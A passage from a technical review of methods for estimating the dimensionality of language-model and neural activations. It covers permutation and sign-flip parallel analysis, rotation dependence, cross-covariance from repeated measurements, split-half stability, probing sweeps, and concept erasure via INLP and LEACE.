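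If the three signal directions in the running example weigh all 1,000 coordinates equally, every coordinate has variance 1.033. The permuted data then behave like pure noise with that variance, and their largest eigenvalue is about 6.0 at N = 500 and 2.16 at N = 5,000. Parallel analysis therefore estimates 2 dimensions at N = 500 and 3 at N = 5,000. Edge counting gives the same estimates, but parallel analysis does not require knowing σ².

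Dobriban and Owen also propose a version without random permutations. It computes the edge directly from the variances of the coordinates, using the generalized Marchenko–Pastur law for unequal noise. It is faster and gives the same answer every time. The researcher can also require a margin, for instance that an eigenvalue's square root be at least 5% above the noise level, which makes false detections very rare in large datasets.

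### Noise that differs between inputs

Permuting a column keeps its overall variance but mixes values from noisy and quiet inputs. If some inputs are noisier than others, the permuted matrix is more uniform than the real noise, so its largest eigenvalue is too small. Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, illustrate this with a matrix that has one signal direction and three blocks with different noise levels. Permuting the columns selects eleven components for this matrix, but correctly selects one when the noise level is the same everywhere.

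Their alternative leaves every entry in place and flips its sign with probability one half. This scrambles the signal, which depends on a consistent pattern of signs across rows and columns, but preserves the size of each entry. If the noise entries are independent and symmetric around zero, the chance of finding a component in pure noise is at most

1 − ⌊qT⌋/(T + 1),

where T is the number of sign-flipped copies, q is the quantile and ⌊qT⌋ is qT rounded down. With T = 19 and q = 1 this is 5%, and with T = 99 and q = 1 it is 1%. The bound covers only data with no signal at all.

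Hong and colleagues describe two versions of the comparison. The pairwise version compares the k-th real singular value with the k-th flipped one. The upper-edge version compares every real value with the largest flipped one, so it selects as many components as the pairwise version or fewer. Hong and Cape (2026), in *Network Signflip Parallel Analysis for Selecting the Embedding Dimension*, extend the upper-edge version to networks. They recommend running as many trials as is practical and using a quantile between 0.95 and 1, and note that neither choice usually matters much for large networks.

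Activation vectors often vary in length, so the choice between permutations and sign flips matters in practice. In the running example at N = 500, one activation vector ten times as long as the others adds an eigenvalue of about 207. Permuting the columns scatters that vector's entries over many inputs, so the reference eigenvalues stay far below 207. Parallel analysis then gives three components, one of which comes only from the long vector. Sign flips keep the vector's length, so the largest reference eigenvalue is also about 207, and neither u₁ nor u₂ passes the upper-edge comparison. Scaling all activation vectors to the same length first avoids both errors but discards any information in their lengths.

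### Strong signals that hide weak ones

Permutations and sign flips both preserve the variance that a signal adds to each coordinate. A strong signal therefore raises the reference and can hide a weaker one, an effect that Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. Suppose the signal variance along u₁ were 200 instead of 24. The average coordinate variance would rise to 1.209, and the permuted reference at N = 5,000 would rise from 2.16 to 2.53. The eigenvalue for u₃ would still be 2.4, which is now below the reference, so the count would drop from 3 to 2.

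Their remedy is deflation. Once a component passes, they estimate its contribution, subtract it from the data and compute a new reference from what remains. In this example, the reference falls back to about 2.11 after the first subtraction, and u₃ passes again.

Deflation can also keep too many components, because each subtraction lowers the reference and may let in another component, which lowers it further. In Dobriban and Owen's simulations, deflation handled strong signals better but gave more variable counts. Deflation also subtracts an estimated direction, which can be inaccurate when a component is strong enough to detect but too weak to estimate well. A stricter version therefore keeps only components whose subtraction should improve the estimate of the signal. Dobriban and Owen believe that only this version avoided choosing too many components on a set of human genetic data, though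 they consider it conservative.

Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, shows that extreme values in the noise raise the permuted reference too. To limit their influence, Jha replaces each entry with its rank within its column before parallel analysis. Ranking would not recover u₃ in the example above, because it leaves the correlations between coordinates almost unchanged for normally distributed data, so u₁ would still take up the same share of each coordinate's variance.

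### Rotating the coordinates changes the count

A more basic objection is that the permuted reference depends on the choice of coordinates. If every activation vector passed between a model's layers is rotated and the neighbouring weights are adjusted to compensate, the model's output stays the same for every input. Distances between activation vectors also stay the same, so the covariance matrix keeps its eigenvalues. But the variances of the individual coordinates change, and these determine the permuted reference. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) shows that the reference covariance matrix, averaged over permutations, is the original matrix with every off-diagonal entry set to zero.

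In the simplest case, all the variance, λ, lies along a single line. If that line is the first coordinate axis, only the first column of the data matrix is non-zero. Permuting a column doesn't change its variance, so every permuted matrix has first eigenvalue λ. The real first eigenvalue is also λ, so it doesn't exceed the permuted ones, and parallel analysis gives 0 components.

If we rotate the coordinates so that the line points along (2/3, 2/3, −1/3, 0, …, 0), the first three coordinates have variances 4λ/9, 4λ/9 and λ/9 and are perfectly correlated. Permuting the columns destroys that correlation, so with many samples the first permuted eigenvalue is close to 4λ/9. The first eigenvalue of the real data is still λ, so parallel analysis gives 1 component. Karasan proves this result at the 95th percentile for any sample of 40 or more inputs. This rotation is possible even in models with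 layer normalization, which allow only rotations that preserve the average of the coordinates.

Any dataset has a coordinate system in which parallel analysis gives 0. If one axis lies along the leading sample direction, every permuted matrix keeps the full variance of that direction in one column, so its first eigenvalue is at least as large as that of the real data. Rotating the axes this way would reduce the count from 3 to 0 in the running example at N = 5,000. The sign-flip version has the same weakness, since flipping signs doesn't change a column's sum of squares. Dobriban and Owen's permutation-free version also depends on the axes, because it uses the variances of the coordinates.

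Karasan tested how much this matters in practice on a method that judges whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The method uses parallel analysis to find a subspace of the passage's token activations, then scores how much of the answer's activations lie within it. The study covered five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and three question sets, one on financial filings, one on scientific papers and one whose questions come with supporting and distracting documents. Each of the 15 combinations of model and question set had 100 passages, half of them containing the evidence, cut to 192 tokens each.

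Karasan applied five random rotations to each model, for 75 comparisons in total, and confirmed that the generated text did not change. Parallel analysis used 50 permutations, the 95th percentile and the usual stopping rule, with at most 64 components. The count for each passage was the median over three layers.

| What changed | Passages with a different count | Passages with a different decision |
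|---|---|---|
| Rotation, full method | 79% (median of 75 comparisons) | 26% (median of 75 comparisons) |
| Random seed of the permutations, no rotation | 74 of 1,200 | 0 of 1,200 |
| Rotation, with centring as the only preprocessing | 1,141 of 1,200 | not reported |

The second row rules out random variation between permutations as the main cause. In the third row, the data are only centred, so rotation leaves the real spectrum unchanged and the 1,141 changes must come from the reference. The full method also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which equalizes the variances but makes the spectrum itself depend on the axes. Karasan also varied the number of permutations, the quantile, the stopping rule and the way of combining layers. Across 72 combinations of settings, the median rate of changed counts stayed between 0.86 and 0.99.

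The median change was 2 components, against a typical count of 39, and the largest was 12. Changes of this size matter little for a rough estimate, but they make comparisons that depend on a difference of two or three components unreliable. The decisions about passages were more sensitive, since about a quarter of them reversed. The size of the change also depends on the rotations. The study's rotations mostly spread variance more evenly over the coordinates, and none was chosen to produce the largest possible change.

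The argument applies to the vectors that pass between layers, where the model's designers could have used any axes, but not to the activations inside a feed-forward layer just after a nonlinearity such as ReLU. The nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, so an arbitrary rotation there would change what the model computes.

### No reference has every desirable property

One might hope for a better way of shuffling, but Karasan proves that no method that uses only the data matrix can do all of the following:

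- preserve the exact set of values in each coordinate;
- give a rotated reference when the data are rotated;
- remove the correlations between coordinates.

A method with the first two properties must preserve the values along every direction, because a rotation can turn any direction into a coordinate axis. The values along all directions determine the whole cloud of points, so the reference is the original data with its rows reordered, and it has the same covariance matrix. The proof needs all rotations to be allowed, so it doesn't cover models with layer normalization.

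Permuting columns gives up the second property, independence from the axes. A researcher can keep it by drawing the reference from normal noise with equal variance in all directions and the same total variance as the data. This gives up the first property, because it assumes that noise is equal in every direction, which is untrue of most activations. Comparing the data with this reference is in effect the same as counting eigenvalues above the Marchenko–Pastur edge with the average eigenvalue as σ², so the count for the 1/k spectrum would again grow from about 65 to about 100 with more data.

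For the retrieval task, Karasan tested two alternative scores that use no noise reference. One used the directions that hold 90% of the variance, and the other gave each direction a weight that increased with its variance. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, but neither score changed under rotation. Both separated passages with and without evidence about as well as the original score, which used parallel analysis. The median AUROC was 0.697 for the first, 0.712 for the second and 0.703 for the original.

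### Matching the reference to the claim

Each method for making a reference removes some structure from the data and keeps the rest, so an eigenvalue above the reference is evidence only for the structure that the method removes.

| Reference | What it removes | What a count above it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-variance normal noise | everything except the total variance | some directions vary more than equal noise would |
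| Permuted columns | correlations between coordinates | some coordinates vary together, for any reason |
| Shuffled concept labels | the link between inputs and labels | the class means differ by more than chance |
| Rows shuffled separately in each layer | the match between layers | the layers share structure |

Suppose a researcher assigns a random weekday to each of the 5,000 inputs in the running example and then estimates the dimension of "weekday" by parallel analysis, permuting the columns. The estimate is 3, because the activations have three signal directions and parallel analysis does not use the labels. The correct answer is 0, which the researcher will usually get by computing the mean activation for each weekday and comparing the spread of these means with the spread under shuffled labels.

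Kumar and colleagues used label shuffling in their arithmetic study. They gave GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B addition and multiplication problems with operands from 0 to 99, and kept the activations at the equals sign for correctly answered problems. Their 108 concepts included the digits of the operands, the carries and the digits of the answer. For each concept, they computed the mean activation for every value with at least 30 problems. They centred the means, weighted each by the square root of its share of the problems, and computed the singular values of the resulting matrix. They then shuffled the labels 1,000 times and kept the leading directions whose singular values exceeded the 99th percentile of those from the shuffled data, stopping at the first direction that did not.

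Shuffling the labels leaves the activations unchanged, so the reference includes any uneven noise they contain. Rotating the coordinates changes neither the singular values computed with the real labels nor those computed with shuffled labels. Karasan's impossibility result does not apply, because the test also uses the labels, which are not in the data matrix.

At least one direction passed in 1,445 of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept. The median rank was nine, the mean 18.3 and the maximum 199. These ranks partly reflect the number of values each concept takes. A digit has ten values, so its centred means span at most nine dimensions, and the median of nine could mean that many concepts were at or near their limit. The ranks also depend on sample size, because with thousands of problems even tiny differences between class means exceed the shuffled ones, and the rank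 of a concept with V values tends towards V − 1.

Passing this test does not show that the model represents a concept separately from related ones. For example, the last digit of 23 × 17 depends only on 3 × 7, and a shuffle breaks the link to both quantities at once. Between 78% and 91% of pairs of concepts had subspaces that aligned more closely than random ones. The Marchenko–Pastur check described earlier tests whether anything structured remains outside a concept's subspace. Kumar and colleagues drew conclusions from it only for addition, because they consider the Marchenko–Pastur edge reliable only when the number of remaining dimensions is less than 0.7 times the number of problems, and multiplication had at most 2,927 problems for 4,096 coordinates.

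Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, gave models descriptions such as "a small guitar having four strings" from a database of 1,854 objects and recorded the activations from which the models predicted the matching word. They then used generalized canonical correlation analysis to look for patterns across the objects that a linear map could read from every layer in the middle-to-late part of the model. To choose the number of patterns, they shuffled the objects separately in each layer 500 times and counted the eigenvalues above the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones. This reference suits a claim about what layers share because the shuffle keeps the covariance within each layer and breaks only the match between layers.

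The median rank over five runs was 1,180 for Llama 3.1 70B, which has 8,192 coordinates per layer, and 1,537 for Qwen2.5 3B, which has 2,048. Neither rank could exceed 1,853, the most dimensions that 1,854 objects can span after centring, so comparing the ranks with the number of coordinates makes them look too low.

The small number of objects also weakens the test. Every model in the study has more coordinates than there are objects, so a linear map from any layer can normally reproduce any pattern across the objects exactly, even when the objects are shuffled. Without the method's small penalty on large weights, the real and shuffled eigenvalues would be practically identical. The ranks therefore depend on the size of that penalty, which Xu and colleagues set to 0.01 by default, as well as on how much the layers share.

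They also tried subspace sizes from 64 to 2,048 for Llama 3.1 70B. The match between layers was nearly perfect below 1,180 and much weaker at 2,048, which they interpret as a sign that the larger subspace includes directions the layers do not share. But 1,854 objects can have at most 1,854 independent patterns, so the match had to weaken at 2,048 whatever the model represents. Repeating the analysis with several times as many objects as coordinates would test the rank better.

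## Measuring twice to remove noise

Every reference in the previous section depends on an assumption about what noise looks like. Repeated measurement needs only the weaker assumption that noise is independent between measurements of the same input.

### Why independent noise cancels

Let x = s + ε be the activation vector from the first measurement of an input and x′ = s + ε′ the vector from the second, where s is the signal. The ordinary covariance matrix multiplies x by itself. Each noise value then meets itself, and the average of its square is the noise variance, which more data cannot remove. The cross-covariance matrix multiplies x by x′ instead:

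M = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢx′ᵢᵀ,

with both sets of vectors centred. Each product contains signal times signal, signal times either noise, and one noise times the other. All but the first average to zero, so with enough inputs M approaches the covariance of the signal alone. In a finite sample M is not quite symmetric, so researchers average it with its transpose before computing eigenvalues.

Running a language model twice on the same prompt gives the same vector, so the researcher has to create a repeat measurement by changing something that should not matter, such as the wording or the surrounding text. The researcher then treats what the two vectors share as signal and the rest as noise.

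In the running example, repeating an input keeps its three scores and draws 1,000 new noise values. With unlimited inputs, the cross-covariance has eigenvalues 24, 8 and 1, and the rest are zero. Its participation ratio is 1.70, the same as the signal's, while the ordinary covariance has a participation ratio of 625. Averaging the repeats and then computing an ordinary covariance would take about 600 repeats of every input to come within 10% of 1.70.

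Repeated measurements can remove the error due to noise, but even a perfect estimate would be 1.70, while the number of signal directions is 3. The two differ because the estimate measures spread rather than counting directions.

The table shows the estimates from two measurements of each input at realistic sample sizes. The last column includes a second correction, explained below, and its typical error.

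| Inputs | One measurement | Cross-covariance | Cross-covariance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 278 | 0.64 | 1.70 ± 0.15 |
| 5,000 | 556 | 1.46 | 1.70 ± 0.05 |
| 50,000 | 617 | 1.67 | 1.70 ± 0.02 |

A true covariance matrix cannot have a participation ratio of 0.64, because its ratio is at least 1. A cross-covariance matrix can have negative eigenvalues, because the noise in the two measurements correlates slightly by chance and some of these correlations are negative. Positive and negative errors cancel in the sum of the eigenvalues but not in the sum of their squares.

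Other noise corrections have the same side effect. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) analyses which papers eleven language models cite, and subtracts estimated sampling noise from the diagonal of a matrix before computing its stable rank. The corrected values ranged from 0.85 to 1.06. Two fell below 1, the smallest stable rank a covariance matrix can have. The paper attributes these two values to slight over-correction and does not treat the corrected quantity as a true stable rank.

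### Leaving out repeated indices

The remaining error in the cross-covariance comes from pairing an input with itself. Before symmetrizing, the sum of squared entries of M is

(1/N²) Σᵢⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ)(x′ᵢ·x′ⱼ).

Terms from pairs of different inputs (i ≠ j) average 641, which is the correct sum of squared signal eigenvalues. Each term with i = j is the product of two squared lengths, each about 1,033. At N = 500, these N terms add about 2,137 to the total, more than three times the correct value. Symmetrizing halves this excess, and leaving out the i = j terms removes it, which gives the last column of the table.

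Chun and colleagues apply this principle to the participation ratio in general. They write its numerator and denominator as averages of products of four activations. For uncentred data, the numerator is the average of xᵢα²xⱼβ² over inputs i and j and coordinates α and β. When both the inputs and the coordinates differ, the two squared activations are independent, so their product averages to the correct value, the square of the mean squared activation. When i = j or α = β, the two are correlated and the average is wrong. The estimator therefore averages only over distinct inputs and distinct coordinates, which makes the numerator and the denominator each correct on average for any distribution of activations.

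Centring adds terms that involve three or four different inputs, so the method needs at least four inputs. Summing directly over distinct indices would be slow, so Chun and colleagues rewrite the sum as ordinary sums minus the terms with repeated indices. The computing time then grows with the size of the data in the same way as for the ordinary participation ratio.

They first tested the estimator on synthetic data with a true dimension of 50. Each entry was the dot product of a random 50-dimensional input vector and a random 50-dimensional neuron vector, plus noise. They varied the number of inputs with 100 neurons, then the number of neurons with 200 inputs. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of both, with a very small bias in the smallest samples, while the other estimates were far more biased. The test mainly shows how well the estimator corrects for sample size,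 because the noise was weak. Its variance was 0.2 per entry, compared with 50 for the signal, so noise alone would have raised the participation ratio by less than one.

The true dimension of a real network is unknown, so the test for real networks was whether the estimate stays the same as the sample grows. In the Llama 3 test with sentences in nine languages, the corrected estimate was nearly independent of sample size. With a tenth of the sentences, it also showed finer differences between layers that the uncorrected estimate did not show. The corrected estimate was also the least sensitive to sample size on recordings from mouse, macaque and human visual areas.

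The Llama test corrected only for the limited number of sentences. Each sentence appeared once per language, so variation in topic and style counted as signal. Using two translations of each sentence as the two measurements would instead have estimated how many dimensions the layer uses for the information that translation preserves.

To remove noise, Chun and colleagues take each of the four activations in the product from one of two trials. They write that this removes any noise that is independent between the trials. Their printed formula also requires the noise to be uncorrelated between coordinates, as it is in the running example, because its denominator multiplies xᵢα by xᵢβ from the first trial and xⱼα by xⱼβ from the second, and so multiplies the noise at two coordinates of the same vector. In a language model, a change of wording moves many coordinates together, which would inflate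 the denominator and make the estimate too low. The product (xᵢ·xⱼ)(x′ᵢ·x′ⱼ) avoids the problem because each noise vector appears in it only once.

One bias remains, because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not unbiased. Suppose the true numerator and denominator are both 100, and the estimated denominator is equally likely to be 50 or 150. The estimate is right on average, but the ratio is either 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33 instead of the true value of 1. Chun and colleagues show that this bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of inputs and coordinates. They also show that its leading term vanishes when the data are symmetric enough, for example when points are spread evenly over a sphere and their similarity depends only on the angle between them. In the running example, the bias is well under 1% at N = 500. Researchers who use many subsamples can reduce it further by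 averaging the numerators and denominators separately before dividing.

### Splitting the contexts of a language model

Oskin used repeated measurements to check the participation ratios that separated his five successful training runs from the three failed ones. He computed the ratios from tables of averaged activations, with one table per layer and one row per token. To fill in a row, he placed the token at a fixed position in many different texts and averaged the vectors that reached the layer's feed-forward block. Averaging over n contexts leaves noise with variance σ²/n in each row, where σ² measures how much a token's vector changes with its context.

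This noise raises the participation ratio, and the amount of noise, σ², varied by a factor of about 700 across the eight training runs. Oskin points out that a better model tends to have more of it, since its representation of a token depends more on the surrounding text. Noise could therefore partly explain a higher participation ratio in the successful runs.

To test this, he divided the contexts into two sets, built a table from each, and computed the participation ratio of the symmetrized cross-covariance between the two tables. No run's value changed by more than one unit, while the gap between successful and failed runs was more than 50. Averaging over contexts had evidently made the noise small enough, even in the noisiest runs.

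The split corrects for the added noise but not for the spreading of eigenvalues in a finite sample, although Oskin presents it as a remedy for both. Both tables contain the same tokens, so the split does not correct for having too few tokens to represent the vocabulary. Leaving out the pairs that match a token with itself would correct for this.

### Cross-validated PCA

A corrected participation ratio is a single number. Neuroscientists have also used repeats to estimate the whole spectrum of the signal. The best-known method, cross-validated PCA, comes from Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues, in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, published in 2019. They showed the same images to mice twice. The method has three steps:

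1. Compute the principal directions from the first set of responses.
2. Project both sets of responses onto these directions.
3. For each direction, average the product of the two projections over all images.

An ordinary eigenvalue uses the square of one projection, so it includes noise. Multiplying projections from two sets of measurements removes the noise, because noise in the second set is unrelated to the directions or to the first set. A direction that contains only noise therefore gets an estimate near zero.

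In recordings of roughly 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, Stringer and colleagues found that the signal variance along the n-th direction fell approximately as 1/n. They argued that a slower decay would make the neural code so irregular that tiny changes in an image could produce large changes in the response. In their interpretation, the code has as many dimensions as it can while remaining smooth.

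Cross-validation removes the noise variance but not the error in the directions, which are still estimated from one noisy set of responses. In the running example, large-sample theory gives an estimate of about s − c/s for a visible direction with signal variance s, where c = d/N. At N = 5,000 the estimates are 24.0, 8.0 and 0.8, so only the weakest is noticeably too low. At N = 2,000 the weakest estimate is 0.5, half the true value. The estimates still add up to the correct total, so the variance missing from weak directions is spread in small amounts across hundreds of others, which makes the estimated tail too heavy.

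Dean Pospisil and Jonathan Pillow found a bias in the estimator and re-analysed the mouse data with a different one. In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, they argue that a broken power law fits better, with a steeper exponent for the later directions than for the early ones. Under this fit, the early directions hold a considerably larger share of the signal variance than in the original analysis. A correction in this direction would be expected if cross-validated PCA makes the tail too heavy.

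Evidence from other species does not settle the dispute. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* applied cross-validated PCA to the primary visual cortex of macaques and also found an exponent close to one. But the recordings covered only 166 neurons, and the paper warns that the exponent may not have stabilized with so few. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports a power law across about four orders of magnitude in human brain scans, with many dimensions shared between people. Both sides describe a spectrum that declines without a step, so neither gives a number of dimensions. They disagree about how quickly the contribution of further directions shrinks.

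### Keeping only the directions that recur

A researcher can split the inputs into two random halves, run PCA on each and count the directions that appear in both. The halves contain different inputs, but a direction of variation that is common among the inputs, such as topic, will recur in both. The cross-covariance instead uses two measurements of the same inputs, so their rows match.

In *Determining number of factors under stability considerations*, Lee and Chen (2024) compare the span of the first k principal directions in one half with the corresponding span in the other. They use the largest principal angle, which is the greatest angle between a direction in one span and the nearest direction in the other. If k is the true number of factors and the signals are strong, the angle is close to zero. If k is larger, each span contains at least one noise direction, so the angle is close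 to 90 degrees.

When k is below the true number of dimensions, the angle between the two halves' subspaces can be large or small. If two signal directions have equal variance, as they do for points spread evenly around a circle, PCA picks an arbitrary first direction in their plane for each half, so the halves disagree at k = 1 but agree at k = 2. A rule that stops at the first disagreement would therefore estimate 0 dimensions for a circle.

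Lee and Chen's simplest criterion averages the sine of the angle over ten random splits, adds the penalty (K − k)/K, where K is the largest number considered, and chooses the k with the smallest total. In simulations with four factors and 1,500 samples, this rule and a second one based on eigenvalues were consistently right, while standard information criteria failed in some settings. Lee and Chen also analysed 1,000 features of mutations in p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, using 100 samples of 3,000 mutations. Their rules nearly always chose two factors, while the information criteria always chose ten, the largest number allowed, and kept choosing the maximum when Lee and Chen raised it to 50. The spans from different samples agreed well with two factors, where the average sine was 0.10, but poorly with ten, where it was 0.92.

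The theory behind these rules requires signals strong enough for the two halves to give nearly identical estimates of each signal direction. The table shows the expected cosine between the two estimates of each direction in the running example, and how many directions a rule that requires a cosine of at least 0.95 would keep.

| Inputs before splitting | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
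| 500 | 0.85 | 0.63 | not visible | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.946 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 50,000 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.92 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.96 | 3 |

The 0.95 threshold is far stricter than counting eigenvalues above the noise, which gave 2 at N = 500 and 3 at N = 5,000. A cosine of 0.43 is still strong evidence that u₃ exists, since two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The threshold tests whether a direction can be estimated precisely from each half, which takes much more data than detecting it. Lee and Chen's simplest criterion also fails at N = 5,000. With K = 10, the total is 1.08 for one direction, 1.12 for two, 1.60 for three and 1.00 for ten, so the criterion gives ten.

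In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether an answer was correct, whether one statement followed from another, or whether a response was safe. They varied the instructions, for instance by asking for "Yes" or "No", asking for a letter, or negating the question. For each input, they took the difference between the model's activations under two instructions. The leading directions of the centred differences form what they call the expression subspace. Its rank is the largest for which every principal angle between the subspaces estimated from two halves of the data has a cosine of at least 0.95.

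The median rank was 8, and the medians for individual combinations of model and dataset ranged from 6 to 9. Each half contained at most about 320 questions, so the rank counts only directions strong enough to recur in samples of that size, and more questions would probably raise it. The rank also depends on which instructions the researchers compared. Comparing only reply formats gave an average of 6.4 dimensions, and comparing only affirmative with negated questions gave 2.9.

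Recurring directions do not necessarily matter for a task. Jang and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the model's judgment under ordinary "Yes" or "No" instructions, then applied it to negated questions, where its median AUROC was 0.694. Removing the leading negation direction from the probe raised this to 0.792, removing three raised it to 0.806, and removing all eight gave 0.805. Removing a random subspace of the same rank had no effect. Most of the eight directions therefore reflect reproducible differences between reply formats that hardly disturb the probe.

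Split halves can also show how precisely a study has estimated a single direction. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write pairs of stories for 1,036 contrasts, such as honesty and deception, and took the difference in mean activations as the direction for each contrast. With 8 stories on each side, two independent estimates of the same direction had a median cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model, which puts each estimate about 47 to 51 degrees from the direction it would approach with more data. These directions still separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, so good classification is poor evidence that a study has found the right direction.

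At 128 stories, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93, as expected from the 8-story figures if each story contributed independent noise. The same calculation gives about 0.98 for halves of the full set of 1,000, but the reported cosine was 0.994 to 0.995. The halves may have been more alike than independent draws, perhaps because both contained nearly the same mixture of languages, genres and story settings.

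With enough data, the difference in means becomes reproducible however many directions a concept occupies, so a high split-half cosine does not show that the concept is one-dimensional. To look for a second dimension, a researcher could estimate the direction separately in each language or genre and check whether these directions differ more than directions estimated from random subsets of the same size.

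### What both halves share

Anything that affects both measurements in the same way counts as signal. Suppose that longer prompts in the running example move the activations along a fourth perpendicular direction with variance 10, and that both versions of each prompt have the same length. The cross-covariance then has eigenvalues 24, 10, 8 and 1, and the participation ratio is 2.50 instead of 1.70. Adding inputs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 1.70. A split-half rule would also keep the length direction and rank it ahead of u₂.

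Chun and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove noise that is correlated across trials, such as slow drift in a recording. They suggest running more trials and averaging over all pairs of them, which they say reduces the error in proportion to the number of trials. This works for drift because distant trials share little of it, but it doesn't remove a confound that is equally present in every trial, since every pair then contains the same error. A prompt template used throughout a study is one such confound.

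The remedy is to vary whatever the researcher suspects is affecting both measurements. Jang and colleagues estimated the expression subspace from some wordings of the instructions and applied it to others. On negated questions, the median AUROC was 0.788 with a subspace from other wordings and 0.811 with one from the same wording. When they swapped the two groups of wordings, the figures were 0.763 and 0.802. Most of the benefit carried over, and the remaining gap is an estimate of how much of the subspace was specific to the wording. A random split within one wording would not have revealed this gap.

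Scherbakov and colleagues left out one language, one genre or one of the two models that wrote the stories, computed the directions from the rest, and classified the omitted stories. The median AUROC was at least 0.993 in every case, which makes it unlikely that the directions depend mainly on the habits of one language or one author. But language models wrote all the stories, so the test would miss a mannerism that both models use when writing about deception. The test also relies on AUROC, which was already high when the directions were up to 51 degrees off. The search for examples in real conversations and web pages is a more independent check, and it found at least one verified example of every concept for every model, though only among the highest-scoring texts.

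Repeating a measurement also cannot correct a choice that the researcher makes the same way each time. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports a participation ratio of 10.2 for a Llama model and 10.3 on a fresh sample of 240 texts. With standardized activations, the fresh sample gave 14.2 and a separate analysis with different texts gave 13.5. Changing the texts moved the estimate by less than one, while standardizing raised it by three to four. Standardizing gives every coordinate equal weight, so it changes the quantity being measured. Close agreement between samples under one choice is not evidence that the choice is better.

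## How many directions it takes to read a concept

A direction can recur in every half of the data and still carry no information about the concept being studied. Researchers can study the concept directly by training probes on labels for it. They can then estimate its dimension by adding directions until the probe stops improving, or by removing directions until no probe works. The two counts often disagree, and both depend on the data and the method as well as on the network.

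### Adding directions

The researcher orders the directions, usually by variance, projects the activations onto the first k, and trains a probe on the resulting k coordinates. Accuracy on held-out examples normally rises with k and then levels off, and the k at which it levels off serves as the estimated dimension. The researcher needs a threshold to decide where that happens. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026), which relates language-model activations to brain activity in people listening to speech, uses the smallest rank at which performance reaches 99% of its maximum. The researchers also tried other thresholds, because the estimate depends on the threshold.

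A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a cutoff. It therefore measures the activation's position along one direction, the weight vector. Any binary concept that a linear probe can read needs only one direction, and the k found by the sweep is the number of directions the researcher had to combine to build it. Suppose the concept in the running example is the sign of the weakest score, c. With the true principal directions in order of variance, accuracy is 50% at k = 1 and k = 2, and 75% from k = 3 onwards. The sweep gives k = 3 because u₃ comes third in the order, but a probe on u₃ alone does equally well. With K classes, a linear probe needs at most K − 1 directions, since only the differences between class scores affect its prediction.

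### Removing directions

The best-known removal method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020. It trains a linear probe, projects the probe's direction out of the activations, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing. Retraining affects the measured accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a probe for the language of a text, trained before any removal, scored 92.5% with ten directions removed and 99.5% with 100 removed, while retrained probes never fell below 99.7%.

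*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong et al., 2026) gives a two-coordinate example in which counting directions by removing them one at a time gives too many. Let S and N be independent normal variables with variance 1. The concept is whether S is positive, and the activation vector is (S + N, N). Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives S, so the direction (1, −1) alone is enough to read the concept perfectly. Projecting out this direction leaves only the position along (1, 1), which is proportional to S + 2N. A new probe on that sum is right 65% of the time, so the researcher removes a second direction and counts two. If N has a standard deviation of 0.1, the second probe is right 94% of the time, and the concept appears to exist in two nearly equal copies.

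If the activation vector were (S, N) instead, removing one direction would be enough. The two versions contain the same information, because a matrix multiplication converts either into the other. Jin and colleagues prove that the count changes from one to two for least-squares probes, with or without a penalty on large weights. They also simulated a target that depended on two directions among eight. The count was two in the original coordinates, but it rose to eight, the maximum possible, in all 200 stretched versions of the space, including some stretched only threefold. When they instead defined two probe directions as perpendicular if the probes' scores were uncorrelated, the count was two in every trial. They claim only that this definition gives the same count after a change of coordinates, not that it is the correct geometry.

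The same happened with activations from V-JEPA 2, a video model, and probes for whether a hand is touching an object. The probes' AUROC was 0.82 in both the original activation space and a version stretched tenfold. Removing ten directions lowered it to 0.67 in the original space and 0.78 in the stretched one.

An earlier study of video models treated tens of successful probes in a row as evidence that a physical variable is spread over many directions. In response, Jin and colleagues applied its procedure to an angle, which takes two directions to read, in a four-dimensional space. With 4,000 examples in suitable coordinates, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. After they mixed the same coordinates, it continued for 5.75 rounds on average. At two directions per round, that would be more than eleven directions, but the space has only four.

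### Erasing a concept in one step

INLP needs many rounds because the best direction for reading a concept is generally not the right one to remove. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because a linear probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean, so every class gets the same average output. Variation around that average cannot reduce the loss if the loss is convex, as the usual training losses are.

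To erase a concept linearly, a researcher therefore only has to make the class means coincide. The centred means of K classes span at most K − 1 directions, so removing K − 1 directions is always enough, and one is enough for a binary concept. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this with the smallest possible average change to the activations:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

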